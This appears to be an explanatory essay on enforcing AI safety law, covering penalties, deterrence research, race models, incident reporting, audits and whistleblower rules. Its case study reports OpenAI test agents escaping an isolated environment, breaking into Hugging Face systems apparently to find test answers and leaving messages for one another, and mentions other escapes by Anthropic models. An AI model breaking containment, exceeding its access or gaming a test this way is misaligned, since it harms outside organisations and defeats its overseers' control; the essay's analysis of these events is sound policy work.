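# Enforcing AI safety rules: penalties, liability and social norms

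## What it takes to enforce an AI safety rule

Enforcing a rule means getting people to follow it by finding violations, proving them and imposing consequences. Most AI rules are new. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to a count cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Many AI laws deal with deepfakes or biased hiring software. A smaller group concerns safety in the narrower sense of preventing serious harm from the most capable models. These laws mainly bind frontier developers, the companies that train such models. They include California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and the parts of the European Union's AI Act on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Older law on computer crime, negligence and public nuisance also applies, though lawmakers wrote it with human wrongdoers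 in mind.

### The enforcement chain

A rule's effect on behavior depends on a chain of six links. To illustrate them, suppose a law requires any company that tests a model capable of breaking into computers to keep that model off the public internet.

1. The rule has to be clear enough to break. If the law required only "responsible" testing, the company could argue that whatever it did was responsible.
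2. Somebody has to detect the violation. An escape that nobody notices costs the company nothing, however large the fine on paper.
3. Somebody has to attribute it to a person or organisation that can answer for it in law. Without that there is a victim and no defendant.
4. An authority, meaning a regulator, a prosecutor or a court, has to decide that a violation took place and act on it. An agency with no legal powers or no staff can hold all the evidence and still do nothing.
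5. A consequence has to follow, and it has to matter to the violator. A company will treat a fine smaller than the profit from the violation as a cost of doing business.
6. Conduct has to change. If the company pays and goes on testing as before, the state has collected some money and the public is no safer.

The losses compound along the way. If people notice half of all violations, investigators trace half of those to a responsible company, and an authority acts on half of what remains, then seven violations in eight have no consequence at all. (The halves are invented; nobody has good figures for AI.)

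Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that everything else a regulator does depends on information, and that it may need the power to demand documents, inspect sites and require audits. They also worried that a regulator that understands the technology much less well than the companies do is at risk of capture, meaning that it ends up serving the industry it supervises. Contributors to the white paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

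### Developers, deployers and users

A rule also has to bind somebody in particular. A developer builds and trains the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own product or business, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. A user is a person who uses a system that someone else has built or deployed, such as the bank's loan officer or a fraudster who asks a chatbot to draft phishing emails.

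Curl and Rozenshtein divide the field more finely, into seven stages from chip manufacturers to end users, and describe a trade-off that runs across all of them. Frontier developers are few and easy to find, but a rule aimed at them is blunt, because the ability that produces a phishing email also produces honest advertising copy, and the developer often cannot tell which one a customer wants. Deployers and users know the context, so a rule aimed at them can forbid one use without restricting others. But they are far more numerous, and some are anonymous or abroad. Curl and Rozenshtein say that traditional enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction whom a court can compel to pay damages or serve a sentence. Where there is no such defendant, they see more value in controls on chips and cloud computing, because a small number of firms supply both.

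Their general advice is to put the duty on whoever can best prevent the harm. That is easy to work out when, for example, a company runs its own unreleased model on its own computers, because there is no deployer or customer to share the blame.

### What a violator stands to lose

The most familiar consequence of breaking a rule is a civil penalty, which the violator pays to the state without a criminal conviction. Damages go to the person harmed instead. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, which matters when a rich company would rather pay than stop.

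An authority that licenses an activity can revoke the licence. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of banks in the EU, which need authorisation to operate and can lose it. Regulators can also exclude individuals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can bar people from serving as directors or officers of publicly traded companies. Criminal sentences are for worse conduct, and in AI they are a realistic possibility mainly under computer-crime law. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

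Unlike all of these, loss of reputation does not require an authority to impose it, because customers, employees and investors can think less of a company on their own. Authorities can contribute to it, though, as financial regulators in the US and the EU do when they publish sanctions that name the offender.

How much a sanction hurts depends on who receives it. A large developer can absorb a fine that would bankrupt a small deployer, and an anonymous user in another country has no licence or reputation to lose.

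### Acting before harm and acting after it

Penalties and damages come after the event (*ex post*), while a licence requires a company to satisfy an authority before it may act (*ex ante*). Drug makers, for instance, may not sell a medicine until it has gone through testing. Civil liability has elements of both, since a company pays after the harm but the prospect of paying can make it careful beforehand.

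The case for acting early is strongest where harm is fast or irreversible, because compensation paid later does little about harm such as an attack on a power grid. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the timing of a rule affects who pays first. Under a preventive rule, the developer pays first and usually passes the expense on to its customers, while under an after-the-fact rule, the victim pays first and must then seek compensation through a legal process that may be slow and expensive. People with small losses often won't seek compensation, even when the losses add up to a large total.

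A preventive rule, however, requires someone to predict the harm, and for a technology with so many uses the prediction is likely to be wrong or far too broad. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from what goes wrong. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities because they feared that early rules would lock in a poor understanding of the technology and might even burden research into making AI safer.

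In 2023, when the debate was mostly hypothetical, the white paper also considered when to require a licence. Requiring one only at release would resemble the treatment of medicines. The white paper suggested that licences for development might be a useful complement, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally long before customers see them, and some models may never be meant for the public. It cited precedents in the US, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins have to register with the government and submit to inspections.

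### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep the models inside an isolated test environment. But they escaped, and over the weekend of 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for answers to the test.

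Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company did not know whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July set off an investigation, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

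### The chain applied to the incident

It is unclear which AI safety rule, if any, OpenAI broke. The harm came from a test, and much AI law applies to products. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model is put on the market or into service. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the episode probably falls outside the Act's reporting requirements for that reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible.

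The Act may still apply despite the exemption. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that it can apply once a company deploys a system internally, so much depends on where testing ends and use begins. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two as unreleased.

California's SB 53 has a different gap. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but loss of control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Neither company's account mentions an injury. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, even if no one is injured, but only where the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk",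 a phrase whose meaning lawyers could dispute for years.

Detection went badly in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, goes further and alleges that OpenAI learned of the problem from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's own technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. If information travels this poorly within a developer, an outside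 regulator has little chance of learning about a problem in time.

It also helped that the victim was an AI company with its own AI-based detection tools. Soon afterwards Anthropic, a rival developer, reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It found that its models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) recount in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's client alert.

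The source of the attack was unclear for five days, until OpenAI came forward. Legal responsibility is still unsettled, because no human ordered the attack. Britain's Computer Misuse Act illustrates the problem, although nobody has suggested that it governs this case. Its basic offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) argues that a further offence, which covers recklessness, probably would not apply to the operator of an agent, because the recklessness must concern the damage that an intended act may do, and here nobody intended the act.

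Cohen and colleagues are more confident about the American equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They think that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and even a narrow route to the outside could count as reckless. They cite a 1991 appeal ruling that upheld a man's conviction for releasing a program that spread by itself across university and military networks. But the provision they rely on applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness is again enough only for the damage, not for the access. The man in the 1991 case deliberately released his program onto other people's networks, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay contained. That looks like a serious weakness in the theory. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, in August 2026, no court had ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in.

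Claims for compensation are more straightforward. An AI agent is not a legal person, so civil liability has to fall on the people and organisations involved with it, and a court can ask the ordinary questions of who owed a duty of care and whether the safeguards were adequate. HSF Kramer notes that it is untested whether an employer's automatic liability for its staff extends to its software agents.

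Enforcement also requires an authority able to act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In the US, law enforcement was involved from the start, but only because Hugging Face had reported the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint now that it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said he saw no malicious intent, and OpenAI had given the company special access to its models. Enforcement that depends on victims' complaints will be patchy in an industry where the victim and the developer may be partners a week later. California's lawsuit does not depend on a complaint from Hugging Face, and it relies on public-nuisance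 and unfair-competition laws that were not written for AI.

OpenAI changed its practices before any court had ruled. It said in August that it had quarantined the model, delayed training runs for its most advanced systems, tightened the isolation of its tests and put more computing power into monitoring. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and alarm at what the agents had done would all have led to much the same announcements, so it is hard to tell which consequence, if any, prompted the changes. The state alleges that the danger continues. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's experience partly supports that reply, and Anthropic looked for the problem only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own.

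## How penalties deter, and when they do not

OpenAI tightened its tests before any court had ruled against it, so the prospect of a penalty may be enough to change what a company does. Economists and criminologists call this deterrence, and they have argued for decades about what makes it work.

### The expected penalty

Discussions of deterrence usually start with the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 (Becker, 1974). It assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses.

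For a company that cares only about money, this comes down to one comparison. Let G be the company's gain from a violation, F the penalty, and p the probability that an authority imposes it. The company complies when

p × F ≥ G.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. The probability p covers the middle links of the enforcement chain, from detection to an authority's decision to act. In the earlier illustration, p was one in eight, so the penalty would have to be at least eight times the gain.

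The comparison shows when a company will comply, but not how large the penalty ought to be. One common answer is that the violator should bear the harm H that the violation does to others. If authorities penalised every violation, a penalty equal to H would be enough. If they penalise only a fraction p, the company expects to pay p × F, and setting that equal to H gives

F = H / p.

Where authorities penalise one violation in ten, the fine should therefore be ten times the harm, to make up for the nine they miss.

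Suppose the law requires a firm called Northlight to test each new model for three months before release. Skipping the tests would let it start selling sooner and gain $40 million, but would expose the public to harm worth $60 million on average. The fine is $100 million, and Northlight has a one in ten chance of having to pay it, so the expected penalty is $10 million. Northlight skips the tests because it expects to come out $30 million ahead.

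| Chance of a penalty (p) | Penalty (F) | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $10 million | Northlight violates the rule |
| 10% | $400 million | $40 million | It just complies |
| 40% | $100 million | $40 million | It just complies |
| 10% | $600 million | $60 million | The expected penalty equals the harm |
| 40% | $150 million | $60 million | The expected penalty equals the harm |

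A penalty of H / p does not stop every violation. If early release were worth $80 million to Northlight, it would accept an expected penalty of $60 million and skip the tests anyway. In Becker's accounting that can be efficient, because he subtracts offenders' gains from the harm to get the net damage to society. This is hard to accept in a race between AI companies, where much of a firm's gain from early release is business taken from its rivals. A lawmaker who wants nobody to skip the tests has to base the penalty on the gain instead of the harm and set it at G / p, which here is $800 million.

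### Certainty against severity

In the formula, p and F are interchangeable. But catching more violators means paying more inspectors and lawyers, while raising the penalty in a statute costs almost nothing. Becker found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to let p fall towards zero and raise F to compensate. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction. But he noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe.

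Raising the penalty and raising the chance of conviction by the same proportion have equal effects only on people who are indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to a larger penalty, and someone who enjoys it responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker knew that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more, which in his model implied that offenders like risk. But people may not weigh penalties as the model assumes.

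Nagin's *Deterrence* restates and refines the conclusion of his 2013 review of research on crime: the certainty of getting caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. His evidence on severity comes mainly from five studies of the threat of prison. One examined California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of similar people who had narrowly avoided a second strike, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented. A study of tougher sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, found no deterrent effect, and neither did two studies of young people who had just become old enough for the adult courts. The clearest success was a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, in which the threat of a short jail term, mild by American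 standards but close to certain, got people to pay.

Nagin concludes that the first increments of punishment deter crime but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little. His evidence on the certainty of punishment comes mostly from policing. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine evaluations of this kind of policing found significant reductions in crime. One explanation he gives is that an arrest brings shame and loss of standing whatever the eventual sentence. A company may similarly lose standing when its customers read about an investigation.

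*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, goes further than Nagin and calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin claims that the evidence for certainty is far more convincing and consistent than the evidence for severity, which doesn't mean that the effect is vastly larger. Curl and Rozenshtein cite his 2013 review when they suggest that AI policymakers may get more from investing in monitoring than from raising penalties. They write of the certainty of "apprehension and punishment", but nearly all of Nagin's evidence concerns apprehension. It doesn't show that a regulator can deter violations by detecting them all if no real penalty follows, and the trial on unpaid fines worked because jail was unpleasant as well as likely.

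This research is also about robbers and drug dealers, so its findings may apply less well to AI companies. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed much less, presumably because police on the street were never what deterred fraud. A company that hides a failed safety test is more like a fraudster than a robber.

### The evidence on companies

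There is less research on companies, and its results are much less clear. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of legal measures against corporate offending. They grouped the results by type of measure, by whether the study looked at individuals, companies or whole regions, and by whether it followed them over time. Of the 25 average effects they could calculate, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four of the 25 were statistically significant.

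None of those four came from punitive sanctions alone. In ten results that compared companies at a single point in time, the average correlation between sanctions and compliance was 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. In two results that followed companies over time, sanctions were associated with slightly lower compliance. The review's findings on regulatory policy, which includes inspections and agency resources, conflicted. Comparisons between groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect, but studies that measured regulation on a sliding scale showed none.

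The review gives little reason to be confident that bigger fines work, particularly since the weaker research designs tended to produce the more favourable results. But it doesn't establish that fines fail to deter companies. Most of the averages rested on fewer than ten studies, and agencies tend to punish the worst offenders, which can make punishment look useless or even harmful.

Combining measures worked better, with small but significant effects on both individuals and companies. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) again found in *What Works?*, a follow-up analysis of 58 studies, that combinations deterred most consistently. They recommended regular inspections together with some cooperation or education.

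The best evidence on inspections comes from workplace safety. Agencies usually inspect after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit are more dangerous to begin with. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's regulator chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matching each pair by industry, region and size. They took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make companies keep fuller injury logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

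Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). The researchers found no sign of damage to employment, sales, credit ratings or business survival. Levine (2012) told Congress that the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years.

A later federal trial by the same three researchers had a weaker result. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that it covered 13,251 workplaces entered in a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, or by 4% at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (the p-value, which is unrelated to the p in the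 formula, was 0.07). Arnold Ventures calls it "highly suggestive". The true effect of an inspection may well be smaller than the Californian figure.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is deterrence. Levine notes that an inspection can work because the company fixes a violation, because the inspector explains something useful, or because managers start to think about safety. The Californian study could not measure the effect on companies that feared an inspection but did not have one. The case for certainty in corporate regulation therefore supports inspections, which provide advice as well as a chance of detection.

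### Persuasion first, penalties on refusal

Schell-Busey and colleagues compare their preferred mixture to responsive regulation, an approach that the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Ayres and Braithwaite picture enforcement as a pyramid, which narrows towards the top because most cases should end near the bottom. A regulator starts at the bottom by explaining the rule and asking the company to fix the problem. If the company refuses, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and in the most stubborn cases suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator steps back down.

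The argument for starting with persuasion is that companies obey rules for different reasons. Some want to do the right thing, and a regulator that opens with a fine may weaken that motive and turn them into opponents. Persuasion also costs less. But a regulator that only persuades is easy to exploit, so companies inclined to cheat have to believe that harsher measures will follow if they don't comply.

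Suppose Northlight refuses to run its tests, which saves it $40 million as before. It is sure that refusing would bring the maximum fine of $10 million, and it could also lose its licence, which would cost it $2 billion. If Northlight sees a 1% chance of losing the licence, its expected loss from refusing is $30 million, so it keeps refusing. At 2%, the expected loss is $50 million, so it agrees to run the tests, probably as soon as it is asked. An observer would think persuasion had worked, although Northlight agreed because it risked losing its licence, a sanction that nobody had used.

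A severe sanction may not be credible. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will often find it politically impossible to use, and that companies know this. Revoking a leading AI developer's licence, for example, would also hurt every hospital and business that had built on its models. Intermediate penalties therefore matter, because companies are more likely to believe an agency's threat of harsher action if it has already suspended one model.

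The small number of frontier developers helps here because, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, companies in a concentrated industry have reputations to protect. But the evidence for this approach is weaker than its popularity might suggest. The two reviews found that mixtures of measures work better than single ones, but that finding doesn't show whether persuasion should come first. Escalation also takes time, and a company's first serious violation could cause a catastrophe before the regulator reaches the second step.

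### Penalties in a race

So far we have assumed that the gain from a violation is fixed. In a race, it depends on what the other companies do, because a careful company may lose everything to a careless one. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this problem mathematically.

In its simplest version, two developers race to build a powerful AI system. In each round, each developer chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs extra and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability r of causing a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first developer to finish takes a large prize. If the developers tie, they split it.

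When the prize is much larger than everything else, the payoffs become simple. The model measures earnings per round, so a developer who finishes s times sooner earns s times as much. Taking the value of the prize to a safe winner as 1, each developer can expect:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | (1 − r) × s | (1 − r) × s/2 |

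Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 is larger than (1 − r) × s/2, that is, when r is above 1 − 1/s. But developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more, and against equal numbers of safe and unsafe rivals, safety earns more only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, the thresholds for r are 33% and 78%.

When the risk of disaster is above 78%, developers choose safety without any regulator. Between 33% and 78%, all developers would be better off if everyone developed safely, but unsafe development spreads because a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets nothing. Sanctions can help in this range. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk to the developers as a group, and punishing unsafe development only slows them down.

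*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han et al., 2021) adds punishments and rewards to a model of a race between AI developers. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, but only by slowing itself too. Whether this helps depends on how much speed each one loses. In an invented example, the unsafe developer moves at 1.5 and the safe one at 1. If the safe developer gives up 0.1 to take 0.8 off its rival, it leads by 0.9 to 0.7. If it gives up 0.3 to take off 0.3, it trails by 0.7 to 1.2, and the punishment has slowed it without changing the winner. A real-world counterpart would be a reporting duty that takes up engineers' time at a conscientious company while a careless company ignores it.

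In this version, rewards speed up developers who are safe. Han and co-authors found that in several scenarios rewards encouraged safety without the over-regulation that punishment can cause when the risk is low. In a further paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), they let developers choose whether to pledge to be safe and punished only those who broke their pledge. This produced good outcomes at every level of risk in the short races they modelled.

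These results all come from algebra and simulation, not from observing AI companies. Nobody knows how much time a real developer saves by cutting corners, or how likely a disaster is. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who causes it. This is a serious omission for AI safety, because harm to everyone else is the main reason to regulate. Including that harm would shrink the range in which speed is worth the risk, and might eliminate it.

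The zero in the table seems likely to carry over. A company that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to cheat other than greed, and reliable enforcement against those rivals removes that reason. Becker's formula covers one offender at a time, so it leaves out this benefit of certainty.

### Where AI strains the formula

If a company believes that reaching some capability first is worth $20 billion, and the chance of a penalty is one in ten, a fine has to be $200 billion to deter it. Few companies could pay that. Even if the chance is one in two, the fine has to be $40 billion. When the gain is this large, an order that keeps the model off the market may be more practical, because it takes the gain away. The larger the gain, the more the company loses from such an order, but the order has to come before the company has profited from its lead.

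A probability of one in ten may also be optimistic. Curl and Rozenshtein note that it is fairly easy to check whether a company has submitted a model for review before release, but much harder to check whether its internal safety practices match its public promises. A workplace inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but it is less obvious what an inspector would look for in an AI developer's records, when OpenAI's own staff misread the signs in theirs. Companies respond to how likely they think a penalty is, and Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that a well-publicised case may matter more for raising that estimate than for its effect on the defendant.

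Deterrence also assumes that somebody chose to break the rule. OpenAI did not decide to attack Hugging Face, so there was no decision to break in that a fine could have influenced. A penalty can still influence earlier choices, such as how much to spend on isolating a test and who watches the alerts, but only if managers see the connection. That connection is easier to see when the rule names those precautions.

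Delay also weakens a fine, because the company can use the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 10%, a $400 million fine due in five years is equivalent to about $248 million today. In the original example, with a one-in-ten chance of paying, that reduction would be enough to make Northlight violate the rule instead of complying. Penalties add no deterrent against the worst harms if a company expects the catastrophe to destroy it anyway, and the courts might not survive to impose them.

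This is a strong reason to penalise the missing precaution without waiting for the harm. Suppose skipping Northlight's tests creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $60 billion disaster. The average harm is then $60 million, the same figure as before. If an authority waits for the disaster, it has to recover $60 billion from a company that may no longer exist. It can achieve the same expected penalty with a $600 million fine for skipping tests, if it catches one case in ten. But it has to discover that Northlight skipped the tests before anything has gone wrong, when nobody outside the company has any reason to complain.

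## How violations come to light

An authority can learn of a skipped test or an escaped agent from the company itself, an auditor or an employee, or by demanding the records. Sometimes a victim or an outside researcher notices something odd. In the AI cases so far, governments have often found out later than most others.

### Reports from the developer

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents".

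| Law | Start | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | The state's emergency services office; exempt from public-records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
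| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | The developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General; exempt from public-records requests |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | Under the code, the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, under confidentiality rules |

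In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The EU's specific deadlines come from a voluntary code. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

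The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter as much as the number of days allowed. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and a developer could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation is over. That argument is harder to make in New York, where the period also starts when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the text on the New York State Senate website. The National Law Review guide to the Act warns companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation.

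But all of these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company that discovers a problem late because of poor monitoring can report it late without missing a deadline. Looking harder for problems also gives a company more to report.

The definitions also leave out much of what has gone wrong so far. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's rule that loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The EU's definition is wider because it includes serious harm to property or the environment, but the exemption for research and testing may cancel much of that extra coverage. Still, the EU duty has led to at least one report, which OpenAI filed about a German wiki that its agents hijacked.

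The public will see very little of these incident reports. California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Illinois has until 1 January 2029 to produce its first. In New York, National Law Review tells developers to prepare safety frameworks and transparency reports for publication, while incident reports go to the state. Customers and investors who might punish a careless company by leaving it will usually have to learn about an incident some other way.

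### Outside audits

An auditor can look for violations without waiting for the company to decide that something counts as an incident. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires independent audits, according to a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The statute requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, so nobody has yet carried out an audit under this law. A frontier developer counts as large if its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

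The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

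The audit is a real but narrow check, because it mostly tests whether the company follows a safety framework that the company itself wrote. The audit duty covers the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor therefore has to look at how the framework deals with incidents, but has no express duty to check that the company reported each one. The state receives only a redacted version of the auditor's report. The company also chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

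*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with older industries where outsiders check safety. Aviation software must meet the DO-178C standard, which requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life so that an auditor can trace the reasons for a decision. If a developer never recorded why it switched off a safeguard, an auditor has little to examine. The paper also cites research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. An annual audit can likewise become a formality that leaves serious problems in place. Some AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them year-round, which might help, but those promises are voluntary.

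### Employees who speak up

An engineer may know the same day that the company skipped a test. Employees are also the people most likely to know about a danger that has not yet caused harm, and the company may have no duty to report such a danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that in California the company does not have to tell the emergency services office about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, but the law protects certain employees who disclose one.

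The protection has gaps. In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" means harm on the scale of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so an employee who sees something alarming has to judge whether it could get that bad. Outside firms that evaluate models receive no protection from retaliation, although they may see the same problems and depend on the developer for their next contract. Illinois defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a member of a safety team, but perhaps not an engineer on another team who happens to see an agent's messages.

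Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send each person who files a report a monthly update, and must tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. This could have helped at OpenAI, where one team noticed warning signs but the company's leaders did not understand what they meant. Employees can also report concerns to a hotline at the Illinois Attorney General's office.

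New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The state's general labour law partly fills the gap by barring employers from retaliating against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In September 2026 the New York Attorney General urged AI workers to report "information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity". The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the office followed in November with a new unit to enforce the state's AI laws, for which it was still hiring lawyers.

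A call for tips is easy to issue and can reach people who aren't mentioned in any statute on frontier AI. But someone who sues over retaliation has usually already lost their job, and an AI specialist has few other employers to choose from. It is not publicly known whether the New York call for tips has produced any useful reports.

### Demands for information

An authority can also demand information from a company. California's Department of Justice opened an investigation after the Hugging Face incident and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the inquiry also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had already notified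 affected organisations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

California sued about six weeks later. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had admitted to his office that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state describes the company's answers to the subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that 80 was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

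OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. The company's spokesman also pointed to stronger safeguards, a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, and the technical and independent reports it had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the replies that NPR and the Associated Press quote, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the figure of 80.

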